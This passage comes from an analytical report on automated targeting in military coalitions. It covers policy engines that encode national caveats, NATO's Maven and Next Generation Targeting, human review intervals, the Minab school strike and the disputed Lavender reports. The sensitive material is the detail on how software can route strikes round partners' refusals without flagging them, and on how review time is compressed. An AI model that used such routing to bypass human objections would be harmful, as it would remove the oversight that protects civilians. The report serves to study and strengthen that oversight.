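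A later version of KAoS controlled who could see the positions of friendly troops. *Regulating the Exchange of Tactical Military Information*, by Bunch, Bradshaw and colleagues, gives sample rules in language close to English. One lets American forces send tracking data to British forces less than five kilometres away. Another requires the Americans to get an intelligence officer's approval before sending certain data to the local police.

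KAoS also had options between sharing information and refusing to share it. It could delay a message, remove details from it or notify a person. It could also replace a unit's symbol on the map with a no-fire zone, so that a partner knew not to shoot there but not who was there. A country could use this to protect a secret patrol from allied fire without telling its allies that the patrol existed.

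The system stored about 1,500 types of military map symbol and the relationships between them, so it could infer that a tank is an armoured ground vehicle and apply any rule about such vehicles. Rule 1 needs similar information. If the coalition's database lists the exchange only as a "communications site", with no link to the town it serves, the rule will not stop Country C's jets.

Bunch and colleagues reported that the prototype worked, and American army researchers adapted it for networks of unattended sensors and for analysts who prepare intelligence documents. These uses all involved handling information, and none tested whether the software could apply a caveat to a strike.

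Researchers in the next large effort tried to avoid writing every rule by hand. In *Dynamic and adaptive policy models for coalition operations*, Verma, Calo and colleagues (2017) argued that the usual fixed rules, in which an event and a condition trigger an action, could not cope with operations that change fast and unpredictably. The team came from IBM, Purdue University and British and American defence laboratories, and worked within DAIS, a US-UK research programme.

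DAIS's *Answer Set Grammar for Efficient Generation of Policies in Coalition Environments* describes software that takes a few past decisions and the circumstances of each. From these it works out a "grammar", a set of constraints that an acceptable policy has to meet, and uses it to produce policies for new circumstances. The researchers applied it to autonomous vehicles and to resupplying coalition forces. They reported higher accuracy than existing machine-learning classifiers, but had validated the software only in the laboratory.

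In a related DAIS demonstration, *Policy Generation for Edge Devices in Coalitions*, devices in an unfamiliar setting learned how to behave from nearby devices, without a connection to headquarters. People can read the grammar a device has learned, an advantage over most machine learning. The researchers said the software would need hardening before military use.

Learning from examples works better for resupply than for refusals. If Country C has approved nine strikes on bridges, software might infer that Country C accepts attacks on bridges, even though each approval rested on facts about one bridge and parliament never discussed bridges. Copying nearby devices would be worse, because a Country C drone stationed among Country A's would learn Country A's habits, and a caveat is meant to make one country's forces behave differently from the forces around them.

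*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) returns to rules that people write. A Policy Card is a file that accompanies an AI agent and lists what the agent may do, must not do and must refer to a person. In the paper's banking example, a payments agent may make a low-risk payment of up to 2,000, must escalate one with a risk score of 0.70 or more, and must refuse to pay anyone under sanctions. The card also names its owner, gives its version number and specifies what the agent must log. Anyone who grants an exception must give a reason and a time limit.

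The paper works through the bank and a medical triage assistant in detail, and more briefly describes a card for software that helps plan coalition drone missions. That card forbids autonomous attacks and sends every target designation to a person. Mavračić checked that his examples fitted the required format, but reported no field trial. A format check can detect a card that expires before it starts, but not a rule that misstates what parliament voted for. He also left the layering of cards from several jurisdictions to future work, although a coalition would need it from the start.

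Mavračić's promotional article *Boundary Crossing* presents a scenario with three coalition drones, each under its own country's rules of engagement. One finds a possible target near a boundary, 47 seconds after new rules arrive. Its card prevents an autonomous strike, locks the weapon and alerts the mission commander, while the other two drones "continue within their own constraints". The article does not specify whether either of those two may attack the target.

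### Maven and the "not for targeting" tag

NATO's Maven Smart System, now in service, applies some national limits automatically. According to DefenseScoop, the alliance finalised a contract for it with the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), which describes it as an AI-enabled platform that connects command systems across NATO. NATO has also accredited Maven for its classified network, so headquarters can use it on real missions as well as in exercises.

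Maven has more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Libertad Digital's *La OTAN pone a prueba sus planes de defensa* (2026) reports that it helped headquarters share information and build a common picture during the exercise Steadfast Duel in October 2026. Neither the number of users nor the system's use in the exercise measures how well Maven applies caveats. The June milestone means the system met the requirements of NATO's operational command.

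Some allies use Maven only through NATO. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, citing Reuters, reports that Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces and mentions worries about dependence on an American company. A Palantir executive told Reuters that neither the company nor the American government can switch Maven off remotely. Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA* (2026) notes that this is the company's assurance, not an independent technical finding.

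Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the chief of AI in NATO's Maven task force, told SIGNAL Media how software can enforce a national limit. When a country provides a commercial image marked "not for targeting", he can put a tag in the image's metadata, the information stored with the file. The tag keeps the image out of Maven's targeting workflows, so "you can't even make the mistake anymore", he said.

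This is a good argument for automation. Without the tag, the limit holds only if every analyst who receives the image knows about it, remembers it at four in the morning and doesn't forward the file to someone who doesn't know. Software applies the limit the same way to every image, at any hour. It also helps a small contingent that cannot staff a red card team overnight. If rules handle the clear cases, the red card holder has more time for the doubtful ones.

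The tag can also keep analysts from seeing information that might prevent an attack. Suppose Country B's latest picture of the telephone exchange shows families moving into the basement, but Country B has tagged it "not for targeting" because the company that took it does not want to help anyone drop bombs. The analyst preparing the strike would never see the picture or learn from it that the families are there.

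Lubecke did not say whether Maven shows analysts a notice when it withholds something. A notice such as "Country B holds a restricted image of this site" would let the analyst ask Country B whether the image gives any reason to stop the strike. Some countries might object even to the notice, because it would reveal what they have been watching. They could instead agree to have their own staff check restricted images for signs of civilians before a strike.

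### Next Generation Targeting

NATO is working to put more of the limits into software. Its Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops the alliance's future capabilities, runs a project called Next Generation Targeting. The project would use AI to connect national systems, and would feed the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and "legal thresholds" into an automated targeting system.

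The project's description says that the project will reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000 and cut the time between information and decision by more than half, and that headquarters could manage with smaller staffs. These are goals, although the description mostly presents them as things the project "will" do. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026) calls the reduction in time a "strategic goal". Neither document says how long a decision takes now, so it is hard to know what half would be.

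NATO planned to test the project at three events in 2026, the last in October. That trial became part of a larger experiment in Latvia called FUSE, which also covered digital networks and defence against drones. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) quotes an American general who told reporters there that the project gives commanders "timely, trusted, and traceable options". After the event, NATO said it would assess the findings and identify the remaining problems, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats*. NATO does not appear to have published a measured reduction in decision time.

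IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* reports that people would keep authority over engagements and AI would support their decisions. But if software reduces 10,000 targets to 1,000, people exercise that authority only over the 1,000. The software might drop the other 9,000 because they matter little, the data is poor or a legal threshold excludes them. The commander would treat those reasons differently, so the software should record how many targets it drops for each.

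The number of options will probably also grow. UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank* relays a report that Major General Christopher Norrie, acting commander of the US Army in Europe and Africa, expects algorithms to help generate thousands of ways to engage targets. The network he described would leave each country in control of its own data. No headquarters could check thousands of options against every ally's caveats by hand, so if these plans succeed, software will have to do most of the checking.

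### What a rule can and cannot decide

Geographic limits are among the easier ones to code. KAoS could already check whether a position lay inside an area or within a set distance of something else. But a programmer still has to ask questions that the politicians may have skipped. If Country C's mandate ends at a border, may its jet stay on the permitted side and release a bomb that glides across? The rule has to specify whether the limit applies to the aircraft, the target or both, and Country C's government should decide which, not the programmer.

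Limits on data use, dates, times of day and types of weapon are also fairly easy to put into software, as long as the records are accurate. If a treaty forbids Country C to use cluster bombs, the software can check the weapon against a list.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Software can check whether an estimate of civilian deaths exceeds a limit such as five, but that doesn't establish whether the attack is proportionate. Two deaths would be excessive if the target were an empty lorry, and might not be if it were a missile launcher about to fire on a city. The value of destroying a telephone exchange can also change in an afternoon, for example if the enemy switches to radios. Someone has to judge the advantage and compare it with the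 harm, and lawyers with the same facts can disagree.

A numerical ceiling is still useful if it can only stop a strike or send it to a person. Country C could set the software to block any strike by its jets with an estimate above five, but it would be a mistake to treat every strike with an estimate of five or less as proportionate. "Legal thresholds" in an automated targeting system have the same limitation. They can catch some strikes that need a lawyer's review, but they cannot show that the remaining strikes are lawful. NATO also has no agreed threshold to enter for when civilians are taking part in the fighting.

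Software can, however, check that a person has made the judgement:

```
IF   no lawyer has reviewed the target since its file last changed
THEN escalate to the legal adviser
```

This rule contains no legal reasoning. It would still send the exchange back to a lawyer once an analyst reported families in the basement.

### Old rules and wrong tags

A policy engine applies a bad rule as consistently as a good one. If a clerk enters the wrong coordinates for a hospital, the engine will keep protecting the wrong location instead of the hospital, an error that an officer with a map might have noticed.

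Some errors arise when people translate a government's decision into code. Lubecke said that countries can attach caveats to the intelligence they provide, and that when his team builds those rules into Maven, the NATO personnel who own the data make the decisions. A parliamentary resolution may therefore pass through several offices before anyone codes it. Country C's red card holder should be able to read the finished rule in plain language and test it on a few familiar targets. KAoS's near-English display would suit this better than code.

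Rules also become outdated. KAoS keeps a copy of the rules on each device, so the device can go on enforcing them when the radio link fails, as it often does in war. But if a drone is out of contact when Country C's government bans attacks on bridges, it will follow the old rules until it reconnects. Its log should at least show which version it used. Country C could also require drones to stop attacking after some hours without an update.

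Each Policy Card has one expiry date for the whole card, so if Country C puts its permissions and bans on the same card, the bans will lapse along with the permissions. The engine could instead treat an expired card as a ban on everything until Country C renews it. This would be inconvenient enough that someone would probably remember to renew the card.

If Country B forgets to tag a picture, the coalition may use it for bombing and discover the breach months later, or never. If Country B tags too many pictures, analysts lose some they were allowed to use, and they are unlikely to complain about pictures they do not know exist. Cautious officials will tend to overtag, because they could get into trouble for a leak but nobody will blame them for withholding a picture unnecessarily. Country B could review a random sample of its restricted pictures each week to see how many need the restriction.

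The design of some systems makes blocks hard to notice. Bunch and colleagues explain that KAoS can enforce sharing rules "without the cooperation or even the knowledge" of the applications it regulates. This is sensible engineering, because a faulty or hostile program cannot bypass a check it does not control. It is a problem only if people are also unaware of the blocks. KAoS could notify them, but only if someone had written a rule requiring it.

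### Fifteen targets without a refusal

Invisible blocks matter most when another country's aircraft can strike the target instead. In a second invented coalition, Countries A, B and C all fly strike aircraft and C, unlike in the telephone exchange story, has no caveats. The commander has a list of 100 targets. Country A's rules exclude 20 of them and Country B's exclude 40, including 15 that Country A's rules also exclude.

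| Whose rules exclude the target | Number of targets | Whose aircraft may strike |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 55 | A, B or C |
| Only Country A's | 5 | B or C |
| Only Country B's | 25 | A or C |
| Country A's and Country B's | 15 | C |

Each country's rules cover only its own aircraft, so the matching software can assign a target that one country excludes to another. Country C is always available, and the software assigns it all 45 targets that Country A or Country B excludes. If any country's exclusion stopped the whole strike, the coalition could attack only the other 55. Instead, the commander sees 100 targets with an aircraft assigned to each. No red card holder has refused anything, because the software never assigned Country A or Country B a strike that its rules exclude.

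The plan breaks no country's rules, because each country's jets attack only the targets that country allows. Yet two of the coalition's three members would not strike 15 of the targets, and the commander's screen doesn't mark those 15. If people had matched jets to targets, Country A's officer and then Country B's would have declined each of these targets, and somebody would probably have asked what was wrong with it.

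The information may still exist in the log. If the engine checks every target against every country's rules, it makes 300 checks and records 60 blocks, 20 for Country A and 40 for Country B. A person would have to compare the two sets to find the 15 targets they share. But matching software built for speed might try Country C first, find that it is free and stop without checking the other countries' rules, leaving no blocks in the log. The engine therefore has to check every country's rules even after it has found an aircraft.

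It could then send the commander a notice before the plan is approved:

> Country A and Country B both exclude 15 of these 100 targets. Both cite expected civilian harm for 11 of them. The other 4 lie outside both countries' mandates. The plan assigns all 15 to Country C.

The four targets outside the mandates may be good ones for Country C, but the commander should look again at the 11 where two countries worried about civilians.

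If the two countries' exclusions were unrelated, Country B would exclude about 40 per cent of the 20 targets that Country A excludes, or eight. It actually excludes 15, which suggests that something about these targets bothers both governments. This does not prove that Country C is wrong to accept them, because Countries A and B may have signed a treaty that Country C has not, or copied their caveats from the same document. The commander needs to know about the overlap before he or she can ask what explains it.

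Country C's red card holder should also get the notice. Country C accepted all 100 targets in advance, perhaps without knowing that it would be the only partner willing to strike 15 of them, and its government may have views about the politics of striking targets its partners refused. The notice could leave out the names of the refusing countries if they wanted privacy, but in a coalition of three, Country C could easily guess who they were.

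Notices become less useful as the list of targets grows. At the same rate, a list of 3,000 targets a day would produce 450 that two partners exclude, and a commander who had to examine each one would soon start dismissing the notices unread. It would help to sort the notices by reason, so that staff could deal with targets outside a mandate as a group and the commander could focus on those where two countries had independently worried about civilians or doubted that the target was lawful.

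## Leaving enough time for a human to object

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a commander who, at 2.47 in the morning, has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. Software from a partner country recommends the target with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has never met the partner's intelligence staff, who have studied the target for 16 hours. An Australian legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice.

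The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's, puts a question to the partner's intelligence staff and authorises the strike. It goes as planned, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months. No published Australian doctrine had explained how to apply the law to a machine's recommendation in 90 seconds, so the commander had to invent a procedure.

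### What fits into 90 seconds

The review interval is the time between a reviewer seeing a proposed action and losing the ability to stop it. Oktenli argues in a commentary for RUSI that a red card depends on this interval, because a national representative has to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis before refusing. He adds that NATO's current standards do not settle how a red card would work at machine speed.

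The table shows one way to spend an interval of 90 seconds. Apart from the lawyer's 30 seconds, the times are invented.

| Task | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Read what the target is, where it is and which weapon would hit it | 10 |
| Look at the newest picture and check its date | 10 |
| Read the estimate of civilian harm and any national caveats | 10 |
| Hear the legal officer's advice | 30 |
| Ask the partner's intelligence staff one question and hear the answer | 20 |
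| Decide | 5 |
| Announce the decision and hear someone repeat it back | 5 |

A person reading four words a second, a fairly ordinary speed, can read 40 words in ten seconds. There is no time for a second question or for the partner's staff to look anything up. The lawyer could read the file while the commander does, but only if both receive it at the same moment. The partner's work took 16 hours, 640 times as long as the interval, so the commander cannot check it and can only decide whether to trust it.

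The confidence score helps less than it seems to. Suppose it is accurate, and 94 of every 100 such recommendations are right. If all seven targets on the coalition's list had the same score and their errors were unrelated, there would be about a 35 per cent chance that at least one was wrong, and the commander would not know which. The commander also does not know whether the score covers only a man's identity or also whether his children are in the house.

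The table has no line for policy. In British targeting doctrine, according to the national security website War on the Rocks, a legal adviser advises on whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser on whether the country should carry it out. The website gives the example of an enemy commander in a compound near an important cultural site, who is about to leave for an unknown destination. Striking him would be lawful but would almost certainly end secret ceasefire talks. A red card holder who has to ask the government about such a case will not get an answer in 20 seconds.

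Whether anyone can lengthen the time for objection depends on why it is short. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent from induced scarcity of time. Scarcity is inherent when no order can relieve it, as with a nuclear missile, which typically takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target. It is induced when superiors press people to keep up with a machine. In the Australian scenario, the target may be about to disappear, or the partner may simply want to get through the other six. The commander ought to know which, because only the first is a good reason to hurry.

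The time to object can also continue after the commander orders the strike. Suppose Country C's jets are 20 minutes from the telephone exchange. The commander can send them at once while Country C's red card holder keeps reading the file, and the holder can refuse until the pilot releases the bomb. This uses fuel and ties up the jets, and a refusal can't reach the pilot if the radio fails. People may also be more reluctant to stop a strike already on its way.

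### One target every 86.4 seconds

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. The time available for each decision depends on how many people are reviewing targets at once and how much they review before the campaign begins. Ten teams working in parallel could spend about 14 minutes on each target at the same rate. War on the Rocks concludes that the pace leaves roughly 86 seconds for each decision, but that would be true only if one person made every decision in sequence and did no review before the campaign began.

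To see how many reviewers a coalition would need, suppose that each review takes one team ten minutes and that 1,000 targets arrive in a day:

```
reviews per team per day   = 1,440 minutes / 10 minutes = 144
teams needed               = 1,000 / 144 = 6.94, so 7
reviewed by three teams    = 3 x 144 = 432
left over                  = 1,000 - 432 = 568
```

The seven teams would have to work continuously, with almost no slack. With 12-hour shifts, the coalition needs 14 teams, not counting cover for illness. If only three teams are on duty, what happens to the other 568 targets depends on the default rule. If the rule is to proceed, more than half of the strikes go ahead without a review.

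National red cards divide the work among countries. If Country C's forces receive a tenth of the targets and its officers review only those, they have 100 reviews, or 16 hours and 40 minutes of work. On average, that is less than one full-time team's work, but targets do not arrive evenly. If 20 arrive together, the team starts reviewing the last one three hours and ten minutes later.

Queues form even without such bursts. If targets arrive at random and every review takes the same time, a standard formula gives the average wait before a single team starts a review:

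```
average wait = busy share x review time / (2 x (1 - busy share))
```

With 100 targets a day, the team is busy 69 per cent of the time and the average wait is about 11 minutes. With 130 a day, an increase of 30 per cent, it is busy 90 per cent of the time and the wait quadruples to about 46 minutes. The team is then already too slow for any target that will move within the hour, but a staff officer who sees it idle for two hours a day might conclude that it could take on more work.

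The first day of a war is likely to require more reviews than the average day. If each of the nearly 900 strikes reported in the first 12 hours against Iran had needed a review within that time, a country responsible for a tenth of them would have had 90 reviews to do. One team can finish 72 in 12 hours, so 18 would have been left unfinished.

Adding teams shortens the queue, but a ten-minute review still will not fit into a 90-second interval unless the teams can divide the work on a single target between them.

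### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* gave at least 175 in March, and Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from Russian state media, gives 168. When the Pentagon opened its formal investigation, the US government had not confirmed any figure, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

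The school's grounds belonged to a neighbouring naval base until 2015. Commercial satellite images suggest that its separate walls and entrances were finished by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The Associated Press, quoted in The Week, found that the school was labelled on online maps and had its own website. The American database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

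The Los Angeles Times reports that one analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The remarks came close to being an objection, since they had an author and a reason behind them, but they had no real chance of reaching the people who chose targets seven years later.

American planners put the site, with its wrong classification, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. According to War on the Rocks, Maven ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and helped to generate and prioritise targets in the war. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, the American headquarters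 for the region, relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Oktenli argues that the compressed targeting cycle removed the interval in which someone would have checked the data. That is his inference, though the officials' account gives it some support. They said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for settling on targets and created a sense of urgency. But they described this as one of several causes, alongside gaps in the information, reliance on AI and cuts to the staff who worked on protecting civilians. Central Command's team for that work had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on the team reviewed the site, and it is uncertain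 whether a review would have led anyone to raise the alarm.

There is also no public record of how long anyone spent on the Minab file. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look outside the file. The database entry had been wrong for years, and a reviewer given ten more minutes with the same file would have read the same wrong entry. A reviewer who opened an online map might have found the school in one minute. Militaries also made such mistakes before AI, as Oktenli acknowledges with the example of the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

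Photo captions in The Week and Fox News put the two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If so, someone could have looked at the building again before the second strike. But a munitions consultant who examined images for Reuters thought the strikes on the school and the neighbouring compound were simultaneous or nearly so, according to Stewart and Ali in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*.

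Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from Iranian state media, cites a CNN report that commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence. If that is true, the problem was less a lack of time than a decision to go ahead despite a warning. The Pentagon has not released its own findings, which might settle the matter. Its investigation began in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to hold the report until after the elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. A House bill would require it to send Congress the report within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would not start while the Pentagon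 calls the work unfinished.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December, when American and Iranian forces were still fighting over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 279*. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported, citing CNN, that a separate review of the intelligence was also late.

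A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission said the failure to verify that the school was a military target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the findings are not binding.

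Minab does not show whether an ally's red card would have worked. Stewart and Ali report that Israel and the United States had divided their attacks by area and type of target. Dividing attacks this way saves time because neither country has to consult the other about every strike, but fewer people from outside the attacking force look at each target.

### The disputed 20 seconds in Gaza

The most quoted figure for a short review comes from an April 2024 report by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system Israel used in the war in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The Cove notes that the report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One of them said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person Lavender had marked was male.

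The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said that its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and called the published figures "baseless in fact". Logs showing when each officer opened and approved a file would settle the dispute. Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, it covers only the last step and does not show how much work came before it.

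An earlier report by the same magazines concerned another system, Habsora, also known as the Gospel. A source said that automation had raised output "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues treat this as induced scarcity, and the arithmetic supports them if the source is right. One team working continuously could give each of 100 targets a ten-minute review in about 17 hours. The number of targets would not by itself explain why staff had "no time to delve deep into the target"; they would also have had too few colleagues or impatient superiors.

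Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel's practice breached the duty to take precautions in attack. That conclusion depends on the reports, which the Israeli military disputes. The same reports put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. The Cove argues more cautiously that an army using such a system needs a written procedure for human approval, whether the officer has 20 seconds or 200 to decide.

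### Experiments with deadlines

Laboratory experiments can show how a deadline affects people who work with AI. The closest to military practice is *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), in which 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, with an average age of 26, acted as drone operators.

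In each trial, a participant read about the enemies, allies, civilians and infrastructure at a site and chose whether to attack. Some cases had a clear answer. In the "moral" cases, an attack would kill enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, and holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the others, and worked both with and without an AI recommendation. After seeing the outcome, they rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

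| Condition | Average feeling of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant, though small on a 200-point scale. AI accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in ratings that the other factors in the analysis did not explain, and the deadline for about 18 per cent. The deadline's effect was somewhat larger in the moral cases, where the average fell from 73.8 to 70.3.

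The participants attacked in 96 per cent of the cases where an attack was clearly right, 2 per cent of those where it was clearly wrong and 60 per cent of the moral cases. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of either AI or the deadline on these rates. They had expected people in a hurry to lean more on the AI, but they do not report how often participants followed its advice or how often that advice was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that people felt slightly less responsible, but not that they made worse decisions.

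The study has other limits. When participants ran out of time, the next case appeared, and the paper does not report how often this happened. The statistics imply that the analysis of attacks included about 28 of the 36 participants and the analysis of responsibility 34, but the paper does not explain why. Participants had no lawyer to consult or government to answer to, and real commanders may feel quite different after a real death.

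Two earlier experiments, which Salatino and colleagues summarise, did look at wrong advice. Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people search luggage X-rays in 4.5 or 9 seconds. The shorter deadline affected their performance with or without a computer's help, and they agreed with many of the computer's incorrect recommendations. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had people assign unmanned vehicles to missions in 12 or 25 seconds, with automated advice that they could accept or reject. They caught fewer errors in the advice under the shorter deadline.

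Experiments on tasks with no moral stakes give some evidence that people miss more machine errors under shorter deadlines. None of them compared 90 seconds with ten minutes, so a coalition cannot use them to decide how long its review interval should be. It could run an exercise instead, planting errors in target files and counting how many its reviewers catch with different deadlines.

Extra seconds may not help a reviewer who has reasons to agree with the software. One is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. Amoroso and colleagues connect it with the habit, described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, of judging from the information in view and ignoring what is missing. They also point to a career risk, which more time does not remove. Officers can blame the software if they accept its advice, but may take the blame themselves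 if they override it and that goes badly.

### What delay costs

The Digital Targeting Web is a British project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. Slides for an industry event in March 2026 listed among its principles that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI responds that this misunderstands safeguards, which necessarily slow a process because they add steps to it.

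RUSI is right about steps that come one after another, but a check can add no time if it runs alongside another step. If choosing a weapon takes 15 minutes and a legal review takes ten, doing both at once means the review causes no delay. A check can also save work by ruling out a bad target before anyone plans the attack. But many useful checks will still add time, and a project manager can cite the word "must" as a reason to drop them.

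Delay can also kill people. If a missile launcher will fire at a town in four minutes, a ten-minute review would finish too late to stop it. The review may also fail to protect nearby civilians, because the launcher could move from an empty field to a block of flats in the meantime. Several practitioners told RUSI that the enemies of Britain and NATO do not feel bound by legal and ethical rules, and that slowing down to apply them therefore creates an unacceptable risk on the battlefield.

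RUSI itself accepts part of this case. It expects a major war in Europe to involve hundreds of strikes a day, too many for ministers to follow individually, and it expects the enemy to try to break radio links. Most decisions would have to pass to middle-ranking or even junior commanders, some of whom would cause serious civilian harm. Ministers would bear the political consequences of strikes they had not seen. That many strikes would also overwhelm a red card holder who has to refer difficult targets to the capital.

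The practitioners' argument is weaker when the target is wrong. A quick strike on a school does not protect any troops, and RUSI warns that false radio and radar signals can trick a hurried force into wasting ammunition. The argument also covers only targets that are about to act or move, and the building in Minab had been there for years. The planners did have a reason to hit fixed sites on the first day, because they hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond. That is a reason to check the sites before the war starts, or to leave a doubtful one for the second day.

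### Five ways to make time

The partners can change who reviews a strike, when they do it and what happens without an answer.

| Remedy | Effect on speed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Approve classes of target in advance | Almost no delay during the operation | Whoever approved the class, without seeing this target |
| Hold every strike until someone answers | The slowest, and some targets escape | A named person for each strike |
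| Review only high-risk cases | No delay for most targets | A reviewer for the risky cases, and whoever set the threshold for the rest |
| Add reviewers | A shorter queue but the same length of review | Clear with one approver, unclear if several share the job |
| Use AI to look for reasons against a strike | Little delay unless there are many false alarms | The commander, though staff may treat a lack of warnings as approval |

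Approval in advance suits a class of target that people can recognise at a glance, such as a launcher that is firing. Someone still has to decide whether a particular vehicle is a launcher. If software decides, Country C's government may have approved the class while a programmer may have, in effect, determined what belongs to it. The June 2025 strikes on Iran had only a few well-studied targets, but "Revolutionary Guard facilities" would be a much riskier class, since the database listed a school as one.

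Holding strikes by default makes it clearest who decided, because no strike happens until a named person approves it. It suits targets that stay in place, such as buildings. But a commander with 568 strikes on hold will press reviewers to hurry, and they may start approving files they have not read. The record would then name an approver for each strike but overstate how much thought went into it.

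Reviewing only high-risk cases is close to a British targeting principle that RUSI quotes, "automation by default, human by exception". Suppose software marks 200 of 1,000 targets as high-risk. Three teams can review all 200 in 2,000 minutes and have 2,320 minutes left. But the software sorts targets using the same data that may be wrong. A site the database lists as a naval facility, with no civilians nearby, could easily count as low-risk. The teams should spend their remaining time on a random sample of the other 800. They could check 232 of them, so each target wrongly classified as low-risk would have a 29 per cent chance of review.

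Hiring more reviewers would be the simplest remedy if governments were willing to pay for them, but the numbers are falling. Hegseth cut several of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and NATO hopes that its own targeting project will allow smaller staffs. Partners with few officers could share part of the work. Suppose six minutes of each ten-minute review concern facts, such as whether the building is a school, and four concern national limits. Three countries contributing to the same strike would spend 30 minutes of staff time on separate reviews, but only 18 if one team checked the facts for all of them. However, nobody would then be checking that team's work.

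AI could also help people who object. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a "live red team", software that keeps testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. According to the article, this could improve oversight without losing speed. It also lists difficulties: software may determine which options a commander sees, people may defer to it, and questioning its reasoning may use up the time it saved.

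An invented example shows the attraction of using software to choose which targets people review. Ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags eight of them along with 90 sound ones. One team can review those 98 cases in a little over 16 hours. Three teams reviewing 432 targets chosen at random would come across only about four of the ten. But the two wrong targets that the software missed are now among 902 that everyone thinks are sound.

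If the software can read only the targeting database, it will repeat the database's mistakes. To catch the error at Minab, it would have needed the 2019 analyst's remarks, a recent satellite image or an ordinary online map. After the strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool has caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it missed. Until someone measures that, a red card holder should look again whenever the software gives a warning, but should not take the lack of a warning as evidence that anybody has checked the target.

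## When the machine refuses

In another invented scene, a planner asks the coalition's software to prepare the attack on the telephone exchange, and the screen shows "Request not completed". One of Country C's rules may have blocked the strike, or a server may have overheated. The planner should respond differently in each case but cannot tell from the message which one occurred.

The table separates five events that could produce it. Answering for an event here means explaining it and putting it right, which is separate from legal liability.

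| What happened | Invented example | Who set the behaviour | Who can change it | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coded national rule blocked the action | Country C's jets may not attack buildings that civilians use | Country C's government, through the staff who coded the rule | Country C's government | Country C for the rule, and the coding office for any mistake in it |
| A safety limit stopped it | The jet is too low to release the bomb without damaging itself | The manufacturer and the military authority that certified the weapon | The certifying authority, after new tests | The certifying authority |
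| The system reported too much uncertainty | The software is 70 per cent sure that the picture shows the exchange, and the threshold is 90 | The officer who approved the threshold | That officer or a superior | That officer |
| A language model declined the request | The model will not summarise intercepted calls that describe killings | The developer, mostly through training | The developer | The developer for the behaviour, and the military office that tested and accepted the model |
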